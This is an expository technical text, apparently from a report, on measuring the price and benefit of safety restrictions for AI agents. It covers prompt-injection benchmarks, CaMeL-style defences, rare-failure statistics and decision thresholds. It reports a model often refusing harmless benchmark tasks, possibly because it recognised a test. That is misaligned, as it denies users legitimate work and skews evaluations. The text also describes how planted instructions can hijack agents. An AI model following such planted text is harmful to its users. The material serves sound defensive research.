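Some off-nominal events are deliberate attacks. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model will process, and the model follows them instead of its user's. For example, if an assistant reads its user's email, a stranger can send a message that looks like an instruction to the assistant. The attacker may then be able to obtain private data or act through the user's accounts. The attack is indirect if the text reaches the model through a web page, a document or the output of a tool. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (University of Illinois, 2026) explains that prompt injection is possible because models process trusted instructions and untrusted content in the same context, without reliably separating them.

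An agent's architecture can limit the effect of planted instructions, even if the model that reads them follows them. It can separate planning from reading, so that the model choosing the actions never receives outside text. It can label every piece of data with its origin and track where it goes. It can also check each tool call against a policy, such as one that forbids emailing private data to anyone not authorised to read it. All three restrict the agent's policies, so their safety benefit and any loss in task performance can be measured.

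### What AgentDojo measures

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for measuring restrictions on tool-using agents. It simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel agency and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or summarising the day's appointments, and combines them with attackers' goals to make 629 attack cases. After each run, ordinary code checks the agent's answer and the changes in the simulated accounts. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because a prompt injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

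| Measurement | Definition | Corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| Task success without attack | Share of user tasks solved when nobody attacks | Nominal return |
| Task success under attack | Share of attack cases in which the agent solves the user's task without harmful side effects | Off-nominal return |
| Attack success | Share of attack cases in which the attacker's goal is met | Harm under off-nominal conditions |

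The fall in task success without attack is the measured price of a defence. Changes in the other two measurements make up its off-nominal benefit. To combine them, an evaluator has to decide how harmful a successful attack is. If h is that harm, with the value of one completed task as the unit, the return under attack is

task success under attack − h × attack success

Like other measured losses, the loss in task success from a defence can be negative. With GPT-4o, many of the defences that Debenedetti and colleagues tested increased task success when there was no attack, presumably because they put more emphasis on the user's original instructions.

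Attack success depends on which attacks the evaluator tries, so a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks does not rule out a more effective one. Choosing the most effective of four phrasings for each case raised attack success against GPT-4o by about another 10%. This brings the measurement closer to a worst case, but four phrasings are still very few.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Tramèr and others introduced in 2025, combines all three kinds of restriction. It works as follows:

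1. A planning model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no outside data. It writes a Python program that carries out the request.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. It stores the tools' outputs in variables that the planning model never reads.
3. If the program has to interpret some text, such as finding an address in an email, it passes the text to a second, quarantined model that has no access to tools.
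4. The interpreter labels the output of every call with its sources and permitted readers, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes, and tracks which values depend on which.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the security policy and blocks the call if it breaks the policy.

The resulting guarantee is called control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as keeping the agent's execution within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Outside data can determine which branch of the plan the agent follows, but cannot add a branch. For example, if no branch of the plan sends an email, planted text cannot make the agent send one.

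The guarantee does not ensure that the data is true, so a dishonest hotel listing can still influence a recommendation, and false information can steer the agent into a harmful branch that the planner wrote for another purpose. The policies in step 5 limit where data may flow, but the interpreter can fail to track some dependencies, such as when a variable's value reveals that the program did *not* take a certain branch.

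The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied systems in which a coordinating agent delegates subtasks to specialised agents. If the coordinator copies outside text into its instructions, the specialised agent treats that text as coming from its user. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data through separate channels, and its interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

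*CaMeLoT* adds a check before the program runs, which can verify, for example, that a confirmation always comes before a high-impact action. It treats a value as untrusted if it cannot determine the value's origin in advance. This assumption is safe, but it could lead *CaMeLoT* to reject some harmless plans.

### Task success with and without CaMeL

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as keeping task performance comparable on AgentDojo. Peters-Gill and colleagues found much larger losses for some models when they ran all 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks. They divided the tools among specialised agents, but this did not make the tasks harder on average. Their agents used CaMeL's planning and isolation but no data-flow policies.

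| Model | Success, no defence | Success, CaMeL in each agent | Success, multi-CaMeL | Attack success, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% |

With CaMeL in each agent, at most 0.5% of attacks succeeded against any model. With multi-CaMeL, none succeeded in 949 cases per model.

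For GPT-4.1, multi-CaMeL lowered task success by 53.7 percentage points and attack success by 36.1. For GPT-5.5, it lowered task success by 20.6 points and had no measurable effect on attack success, because every attack already failed without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not show that GPT-5.5 is immune, since participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every frontier model tested. The benchmark's attacks are too weak to measure how much protection CaMeL adds for GPT-5.5.

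The result for Claude Fable 5 depends on how refusals are counted. The model often refused harmless tasks, possibly because it recognised a test of prompt injection. On the 45 tasks without refusals, success fell from 91.1% for the undefended agent to 84.4% with multi-CaMeL, a loss of 6.7 points, compared with 16.5 on all 97 tasks. But the percentages imply that the undefended agent solved 26 of the other 52 tasks and multi-CaMeL solved 13. The undefended agent therefore did not refuse all of those tasks, and leaving them out may understate the loss.

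On 112 industrial maintenance tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered success from 87.5% to 79.5% for GPT-5.5 and from 88.4% to 67.9% for Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 had lost more than Claude Fable 5 on the first benchmark. On both benchmarks, the two strongest models lost less on average than the other three, probably because they were better at anticipating what a plan would need. Most of these success rates have a margin of error of 6 to 10 points.

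A deployed system would probably lose somewhat more, because it would also need data-flow policies, which forbid further actions.

### Tasks that CaMeL cannot plan

Suppose a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list stored in a shared document. The planner is not allowed to read the list, but it cannot write the program without knowing what is on it. An undefended agent would read the list and then choose its next action. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most task failures under CaMeL similarly occurred because the need for another action became clear only after a tool had returned its result.

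Part of this loss comes from the safety requirement. If outside text must never add an action, the agent cannot do tasks whose actions are specified only in outside text. Other losses come from the architecture. For example, the planner needs each tool's output format in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these formats to the tool descriptions. Programs also sometimes continued with data for the wrong machine or dates, because the planner could not detect when a tool returned something other than what the user requested.

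Planning is even harder for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to this setting by having the planner prepare for many possible screens. The average plan had 213 lines of code and 40 conditional branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches on AgentDojo. About half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run did not use.

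They report that their system retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. The figure comes from 109 tasks that an undefended agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved. The restricted agent solved 62 of them (57%) in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) in a single attempt. A user can benefit from five attempts only if something can recognise the successful one and the failed ones do no lasting damage. However, the comparison is biased against the restricted agent, because it includes only tasks that the undefended agent had solved, and that agent would probably fail some of them if it tried again.

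A smaller model scored 24.4% without the restriction and 29.0% with it, but the restricted agent had three attempts at each task. With one attempt, the restricted agent scored 22.0%. To measure how much a restriction lowers an agent's score, evaluators should give both agents the same number of attempts.

### Why short tasks can understate the price

AgentDojo contains few tasks of the kind that CaMeL cannot plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. A defence that failed on only those six would lower task success by at most 6.2 percentage points. If half of a company's tasks were of this kind, the same defence could lower task success there by up to 50 percentage points.

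All 60 tasks in the AgentDyn benchmark require replanning, and each also contains a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 on AgentDojo. These are some of the results with GPT-4o:

| Defence | Task success without attack | Task success under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
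| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The tool filter makes the agent choose its tools before it reads any outside data. DRIFT also starts from a plan, but a second component can approve departures from it. Progent updates the agent's permissions as it works, but had trouble assigning the right ones when there were many tools.

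CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Its perfect score against attacks is uninformative here because a switched-off agent would get the same three zeros. With the formula above, CaMeL has a higher return under attack than the undefended agent if h is above 1.47, meaning one successful attack does more harm than about one and a half completed tasks are worth. DRIFT beats the undefended agent if h is above 0.77, and CaMeL beats DRIFT only if h is above about 33.

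The models in the table are old, but Li and colleagues report that the defences were still inadequate with GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5. The AgentDyn tasks differ from AgentDojo's in several ways, so the results do not isolate the effect of length.

Task length alone could matter. Suppose an undefended agent gets each step right with probability 0.98 and a restricted agent with probability 0.95, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the task.

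| Steps | Undefended success | Restricted success | Loss in points | Share of success retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92.2% | 81.5% | 10.8 | 88% |
| 10 | 81.7% | 59.9% | 21.8 | 73% |
| 40 | 44.6% | 12.9% | 31.7 | 29% |
| 100 | 13.3% | 0.6% | 12.7 | 4% |

A benchmark of four-step tasks would measure a loss of about 11 points, roughly a third of the loss at 40 steps. At 100 steps the loss in points is small again, but only because the undefended agent usually fails too. Evaluators should therefore report both agents' success rates at each task length and list separately the tasks that require replanning. Real agents can often correct an error, so their success rates may fall more slowly with task length than those in this table.

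### Defences trained into the model

CaMeL's interpreter blocks forbidden calls whatever the model proposes. Developers can also train the model to ignore planted instructions. Training leaves every action available and only changes how likely the model is to choose it, so there is no fixed restricted class and no guarantee that the model will avoid a forbidden call. The subset inequality therefore does not apply, and training can raise or lower task success.

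Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, argue that such training severely damages agents. They tested models on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and report that defended models timed out on 99% of them, compared with 13% for undefended models. These two figures come from different models:

| Model | Defence | First action refused or invalid | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 3.1% | 13.4% |
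| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 77.3% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 47.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 5.2% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 2.1% | 49.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 76.3% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 46.4% | 99.0% |

StruQ trains a model to distinguish marked instructions from data, and SecAlign trains it to prefer safe responses over ones that obey injected instructions. SecAlign raised the timeout rate from 49.5% to 99.0% for Mistral-7B and from 13.4% to 36.1% for Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B with StruQ failed on its first action in 77% of tasks but timed out in fewer than 20%, so it must often have recovered. The first-action failures cannot be a reaction to suspicious data, because the agent had not yet read any data. Meta SecAlign did almost as well as undefended Llama-3-8B, but it is based on the newer Llama-3.1-8B.

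These models are small by current standards, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and each run ended after ten steps. The researchers also inserted attack-like phrases into tool outputs with 30% probability at each step, so the later steps do not represent ordinary use. Li and Zhao define completion as finishing with a correct result, yet their completion and timeout rates always add up to 100%, which would mean that no run finished with a wrong answer. That is implausible for such small models, so the completion rate probably counts every finished run, whether or not the answer was right.

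The study's claim that defence training also weakens security is less well supported. Li and Zhao started with 1,000 single prompts, which they describe in the abstract as adversarial, although half were harmless in the only experiment they break down. They then selected a difficult subset of 289 attacks and 61 harmless prompts. On this subset, undefended Llama-3-8B refused 83% of the attacks, while the versions with StruQ and SecAlign refused 37% and 27%. But Li and Zhao had included 160 of these attacks because an undefended model refused them and a defended one complied. The subset therefore shows that such failures occur, but not how common they are.

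Other trained defences did not reduce task success. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports that additional training of Llama 3.1 8B raised task success under attack from 24.9% to 31.8% on the easiest AgentDojo tasks, though the margins of error overlap. Attack success fell from 4.2% to 0.9%. On AgentDyn, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign completed 55% of tasks without attacks, compared with 10% for the model it was based on. Its attack success rate was still 9%, much higher than DRIFT's with GPT-4o. The Autonomy Tax results are therefore evidence only about particular training methods on small models.

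### The alignment tax and costs that task success misses

The alignment tax is what developers give up by making an AI system aligned (roughly, making it do what its designers intend) instead of building an unaligned one. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* includes developers' time, extra computation and lost performance. If the tax is zero, developers have no reason to deploy the unaligned system. At the other extreme, alignment removes all of the system's performance, as CaMeL did on AgentDyn. The drop in task success under a restriction measures only the lost performance.

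Defences with similar task success can differ greatly in how much extra computation they need. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, the adapted version of CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the undefended agent. Fides, another system that isolates the planner, used 29.6 times as many because it consulted the planner again at every step. Making five attempts, which produced the 57% figure, also takes far more computation than the single attempt that produced 28%. This extra computation is one reason to apply the strictest protection selectively.

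Token counts are an imperfect measure of money and time. In COBRA, a defence described in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), the quarantined model used 78% of the tokens in one configuration. It ran on local hardware, so no outside provider charged for those tokens, although the hardware has its own cost. Delay depends on how much of the work runs in parallel. Five attempts at once may take little longer than one, but a planner that has to respond before every action slows the whole task.

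Refusing legitimate requests lowers task success on a benchmark only if the benchmark contains the kinds of request that trigger refusals. AgentDojo has few helpful instructions in its outside data, so a defence can ignore all such instructions and lose little task success. On AgentDyn, ProtectAI's detector could not distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones, and GPT-4o's task success without attacks fell from 53.3% to zero with the detector in place.

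Human approvals take up the user's time, but task success doesn't measure how often an agent asks for them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the share of consequential actions that an agent can carry out securely without human approval. A strict architecture can have an advantage on this measure because nobody needs to check the actions it can prove safe. AgentDyn's results leave this out, since Li and colleagues told the agents not to ask for confirmation. Some defences might have completed more tasks if the agents could have asked, but users would have spent time answering.

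## Estimating small losses and rare failures from a finite number of runs

A benchmark of 97 tasks, like AgentDojo, can detect a defence that halves task success, but not one that lowers it by two percentage points, nor a failure that occurs once in ten thousand runs. Small losses and rare failures need different experiments. The loss from a restriction is often a small difference between two averages, which evaluators can measure more precisely by running the agent with and without the restriction on the same tasks. The benefit is often a change in the rate of a rare event. Most ordinary runs don't include the event, so evaluators have to provoke it or infer its rate from other data.

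### Detecting a two-point fall in success

Suppose an unrestricted agent solves 80% of tasks and a restricted one solves 78%. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (the test's power), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. If each agent gets its own random sample of tasks, the number of runs per agent is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (variance of A + variance of B) / (difference)²

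The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. A result that is either success or failure has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for the first agent and about 0.172 for the second. This gives n ≈ 6,500. Detecting a one-point fall would take about four times as many runs.

If both agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract one result from the other within each task. The variance of that difference is

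variance of A + variance of B − 2ρ·√(variance of A × variance of B)

where ρ is the correlation between the two agents' results. Tasks that both agents solve, or that both fail, no longer add noise to the comparison.

| Correlation ρ | Tasks that only one agent solves | Runs per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 6,500 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 3,250 |
| 0.9 | 3% | 650 |

A filter that rarely intervenes should leave most results unchanged, so pairing runs with and without the filter on the same tasks should help most with the mildest restrictions, whose performance losses are also the hardest to detect. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 pairs of language models from a public leaderboard and found that pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala also warns against multiplying a sample size based on one model's variance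 by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores. This gives only about half the required number, because the variance of the difference includes both models' variances.

Even with pairing, many benchmarks are too small to detect small losses. With one run per task and a correlation of 0.5, AgentDojo's 97 tasks can reliably detect a drop from 80% only if it is at least about 12 points. Its 629 attack cases reuse the same user tasks, so they provide less information than 629 unrelated cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for related questions could triple the standard error of a model's score.

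### Repeated runs and shared seeds

Language-model agents often solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Over ten tests of each configuration, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero did not remove the variation. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the formula above requires nine full passes through the benchmark per agent to detect a difference of two points, and 36 to detect a difference of one point.

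Repetition removes only part of the uncertainty. Miller separates the variation between runs of the same task from the variation between tasks:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / (difference)²

Here n is the number of tasks, K is the number of runs per task, σ_A² and σ_B² are the agents' average variances across runs of the same task, and ω² measures how much the true difference between the agents varies from task to task. In Miller's example with 198 tasks, raising K from 1 to 10 lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. More runs could not lower it below about 6.6 points, because repeating tasks does not reduce ω². An evaluator who wants to predict performance on new tasks has to account for ω², which can be ignored only if those 198 tasks are all that matter.

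Repeating runs is still often worthwhile. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that in paired comparisons, results typically vary more between runs than between tasks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, combining paired comparisons with averaging over runs reduced the difference needed for statistical significance from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

In a simulator, evaluators can also pair runs by giving them the same seed, the number that starts the random number generator, so that both can have the same weather, layout or falling pallet. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compared a simulated economy with and without a basic income, using 22 seeds. The correlation between matching runs was usually above 0.9, and at 0.9 each run gives about as much information as ten independent ones. In one comparison, the paired analysis put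 the change in wealth inequality between −0.052 and −0.027. An analysis that ignored the pairing gave a range from −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

Shared seeds don't help if the results with and without the filter are uncorrelated, and they make the estimate less precise if the correlation is negative. The environment should have its own random number generator, so that an extra action by the filter doesn't change every later event. Shared seeds probably help little with language-model agents. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs of the same agent often diverge within the first few percent of their text.

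With few runs, an evaluator can easily get the sign of a difference wrong. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) finds that when combinations of coding agents and models are compared using three runs of each, the weaker combination has the higher average in 28% to 44% of possible draws. It recommends basing the sample size on the smallest difference that would change a decision. For a safety restriction, that would be the largest loss the designers are willing to ignore.

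### What a test without failures establishes

Suppose a restricted agent completes n independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

1. (1 − p)^n = 0.05
2. n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n

If none of n independent runs fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. A bound of 1% therefore takes about 300 runs without a failure, and a bound of 0.01% takes about 30,000. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

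Safety tests for language models are often much smaller than this. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that responds harmfully to one prompt in a thousand has a 73% chance of giving no harmful responses in a 313-prompt test. The largest test it reviews has 2,100 prompts, and even finding no harmful responses in that test is consistent with a harmful response rate of one in 701.

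The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how thorough the detection was before interpreting a count of zero. If a monitor catches only half of an agent's failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Measuring a benefit is harder still, because it requires estimating two failure rates. Suppose a restriction halves the rate from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000. Detecting this takes about 470,000 runs per agent by the earlier formula. Even if the restriction never causes a new failure and pairing works perfectly, it still takes about 160,000 runs per agent.

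Evaluators can avoid most of these runs by injecting the dangerous event. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark plan for agents that operate computer networks, replays the same faults for agents with different kinds of access, then analyzes mainly the faults that lead to damage with one kind of access but not the other.

Estimates of tail cost have a similar problem. Tetteh and Fleming averaged the costs of the worst ten of 100 episodes, so one episode that cost 250 more would have raised the result by 25, the entire safety budget. The estimate can also be too low on average. Their example policy costs 100 in one episode in ten and nothing in the rest, so its true tail cost is 100. An estimate from 100 episodes can never exceed 100, and it falls below 100 whenever fewer than ten episodes are bad, which happens nearly half the time, so it averages about 88.

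### Searching for failures

Testers can learn more from each run by choosing the conditions in which the agent is most likely to fail. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, did this with agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated humanoid standing. They trained a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track. Fully trained agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the researchers trained the network on data from earlier in the agents' training, when failures were more common. They then drew many starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

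For the median driving agent, random testing took about 1,000 episodes to find a failure and the search took 5. For the median humanoid agent, random testing took 110,000 episodes and the search took 33. The method relies on the finished agent failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures. A restriction added after training could change how the agent fails and make the predictor less useful.

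A search cannot find anything worse than the true worst case. If testers measure each return accurately, the lowest return they find is therefore at least as high as the true worst-case return. Call the difference the search gap. Then

measured benefit = true benefit + restricted agent's search gap − unrestricted agent's search gap

Suppose the true worst-case returns are −400 without the restriction and −100 with it, for a benefit of 300. If a thorough search of the unrestricted agent finds the −400, but a brief search of the restricted agent finds nothing below 50, the measured benefit is 450. This is too high because the search of the restricted agent was too weak. A weak search of the unrestricted agent would instead understate the benefit.

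Evaluators therefore need to search equally hard for failures in both agents, with the same number of runs and the same freedom to adapt the search to each agent. Replaying attacks that worked on the unrestricted agent is not enough, because designers may have built the restriction to stop exactly those attacks. For one humanoid agent, Uesato and colleagues replayed the situations in which it had failed during training and found no failures, although it did fail in other situations.

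The same number of runs may miss more of the restricted agent's failures than the unrestricted agent's, because the restricted agent's failures may be rarer. Testers can plot the lowest return found against the number of runs for each agent. If the restricted agent's curve is still falling when the search ends, the measured benefit is probably too high. Testers should also repeat the worst case with fresh runs, because the lowest of many noisy averages can be low by chance.

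### Sampling dangerous conditions more often

A search finds examples of failure but doesn't measure how often failures occur. To estimate the rate, testers can use importance sampling, in which they run the agent more often in dangerous conditions and then correct for the extra runs. If a condition has probability p in ordinary use and q in the test, each failure in that condition counts as p/q failures.

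Suppose roads are icy in 1% of ordinary runs, and testers put half of their 1,000 runs on ice. Each failure on ice then counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 failures. If the agent fails ten times, always on ice, the estimated failure rate in ordinary runs is 10 × 0.02 / 1,000, or one in 5,000. A thousand ordinary runs would have included only about ten on ice and probably no failures.

Uesato and colleagues also used their predictor in this way. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% probability, they needed 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000. They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those versions. With reweighting, they selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

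Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a particular question. They created an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations, then sampled answers from it. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. On tests of misuse and misalignment, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

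A low failure rate can matter when a model is sampled many times. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when sampled once per request, and to 74% of them at least once when sampled 10,000 times per request.

Calculating the weights requires the exact probability of each answer under both models, which evaluators may not have for a commercial model. In a long agent run, each weight is the product of ratios for thousands of words, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. If the unsafe version rarely produces one kind of harmful answer, a small sample will usually miss it and the estimate will be too low. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second model by sampling from the original one and periodically shifting effort towards partial answers that seem more likely to lead to the rare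 event.

### Extrapolating from the highest observed risks

Testers can also use near-failures to predict failures they have not seen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that each query leads to a harmful output, even when no sampled output was harmful. They converted each probability p to the score −ln(−ln p) and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that scored at least as high. Extending the line gives an estimate of the highest probability of harm for any single query in a much larger set.

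For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and on a straight line it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 0.6%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 2%.

Jones and colleagues tested this with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly measuring the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A forecast within a factor of ten is useful as a warning, but an error that large could easily exceed the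 difference between a restricted and an unrestricted agent.

The method assumes that the line stays straight and that the test contains the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) found that on real prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven language models tested. A filter could make this worse. If it stops every familiar kind of failure, the remaining failures may come from a rare kind of input that the filter does not recognise and the test does not contain. The forecast would then be too low for the restricted agent in particular, making the filter's benefit look too large.

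Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. In a gridworld with rare traps, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 and also improved the agent's return. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, it reduced the error by a factor of about 60.

### Guarantees without a model of the distribution

Conformal methods need no assumption about the shape of the tail because they use only the ranks of the losses. Suppose we have the losses from 99 past runs, and the next run is exchangeable with them, meaning that every ordering of the 100 runs is equally likely. Then the chance that the next run has a larger loss than all the others is at most 1%, whatever the distribution of losses.

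*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) uses this idea to limit how often a new policy harms someone compared with the status quo. A treatment can improve the average outcome and still harm many people, for example if it helps 60% of them and harms the other 40% by the same amount. The method treats a new person only if a conformal test gives enough evidence against harm. The chance that the person is treated and does worse because of it is then at most a chosen level α. At α = 5%, the expected number of people harmed among 1,000 new cases is at most 50.

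In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment, so Jin and Egami have to use indirect evidence of harm. Evaluators of a simulated agent can run each task with and without a restriction and count the tasks on which the restriction makes the result worse, even when the average improves.

With data from a randomised experiment, the guarantee holds for a finite sample and does not depend on an accurate model of outcomes. A poor model can make the method withhold useful treatments, but it does not raise the limit on harm. The guarantee does assume that the new case comes from the same population as the data, and it holds on average across cases, not for every type of case. In the simple ranking example, a 1-in-10,000 guarantee would take 9,999 past runs. The guarantee would also fail against an attacker who studies the agent before choosing an input, because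 that input is not exchangeable with the earlier ones.

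## Deciding whether the restriction is worth its price

Whether a restriction is worth its price depends on how often something goes wrong. In the three-policy example, banning policy A has a price of 6 in every ordinary run and a benefit of 460 only when something goes wrong, so designers can't simply subtract the price from the benefit.

### The break-even probability

Let ε be the probability of off-nominal conditions. On average, a restriction loses (1 − ε)·price and gains ε·benefit. The two are equal when

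1. (1 − ε)·price = ε·benefit
2. price = ε·(price + benefit)
3. ε = price / (price + benefit)

This value is the break-even probability. If off-nominal conditions are more likely than this, the restriction raises the expected return. In the example, A returns 100 under the nominal model and −400 under the off-nominal model, B returns 94 and 60, and C returns 70 under both.

| Change of policy | Price | Benefit | Break-even probability |
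|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 6 | 460 | 1.3% |
| A to C | 30 | 470 | 6.0% |
| B to C | 24 | 10 | 70.6% |

If ε is 10%, the expected returns are 50 for A, 90.6 for B and 70 for C. A designer who compares only A and C will conclude that banning both A and B is worthwhile, since 10% is above 6% and the expected return rises by 20. But banning A alone would raise it by 40.6. Banning B as well loses about half of that gain, and the designer can't see this loss from the combined figure. Designers should therefore judge each further restriction by its marginal price and benefit, given the restrictions already in place.

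The order of the restrictions can matter. If designers ban B first, they still pick A, so the ban seems to have no effect. Designers can catch this by imposing all the restrictions and then lifting each one separately. In the example, this shows that the ban on B is worth keeping only if ε is above 70.6%.

Medical decision theory uses the same formula to decide when doctors should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer, which recommends treatment when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treatment to a patient with the disease, and H is the net harm to a patient without it. With B = 460 and H = 6, the threshold is again 1.3%.

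Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that this formula counts outcomes twice if the disease is defined by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a new blood clot. Similarly, if "off-nominal" means that a warehouse robot hits a fallen pallet, the safety filter itself changes ε. Designers should define the condition as a pallet falling, which does not depend on what the robot does. If they cannot separate the condition from the outcome, they can use the researchers' alternative threshold, which is the harm from treatment divided by the share of bad outcomes it prevents. In the earlier warehouse example, the filter lowered the return from deliveries by 0.05 per run and prevented 80% of the crash losses. The filter is worthwhile because crash losses without it were 0.1 per run, above the threshold of 0.05/0.8 = 0.0625.

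The formula for ε also assumes a single off-nominal model. If there are several, the two policies may have their worst cases under different models. The difference between their worst-case returns is then not a gain the agent would ever receive. In that case, designers should multiply the gain or loss under each model by that model's probability and add the results.

Designers only need to know whether ε is above or below the break-even point. If no off-nominal conditions occur in about 230 independent runs, the 95% upper bound on ε is 1.3% by the rule of three. Those runs have to come from real use rather than from a simulator that omits the danger.

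### Rules that do not rely on a known probability

Designers who cannot estimate ε can use other rules to choose. The table applies four of them to the example, without allowing the agent to randomise between policies.

| Rule | What the designers supply | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise a weighted average of the best and worst cases | A set of models and a weight on the best case | B for weights between 0.29 and 0.987 |
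| Maximise expected return subject to a floor on the worst case | A set of models, a guess at ε and a permitted shortfall | B if ε is below 70.6% and the shortfall is at least 10 but below 470 |
| Minimise the largest regret | A set of models | B |
| Treat safety as a fixed constraint | A limit that every policy must meet | B if no return may fall below 0, C if none may fall below 65 |

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed the weighted average in 1951, for situations in which people have too little evidence to assign probabilities. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) writes the score of an option as

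α·(best-case return) + (1 − α)·(worst-case return)

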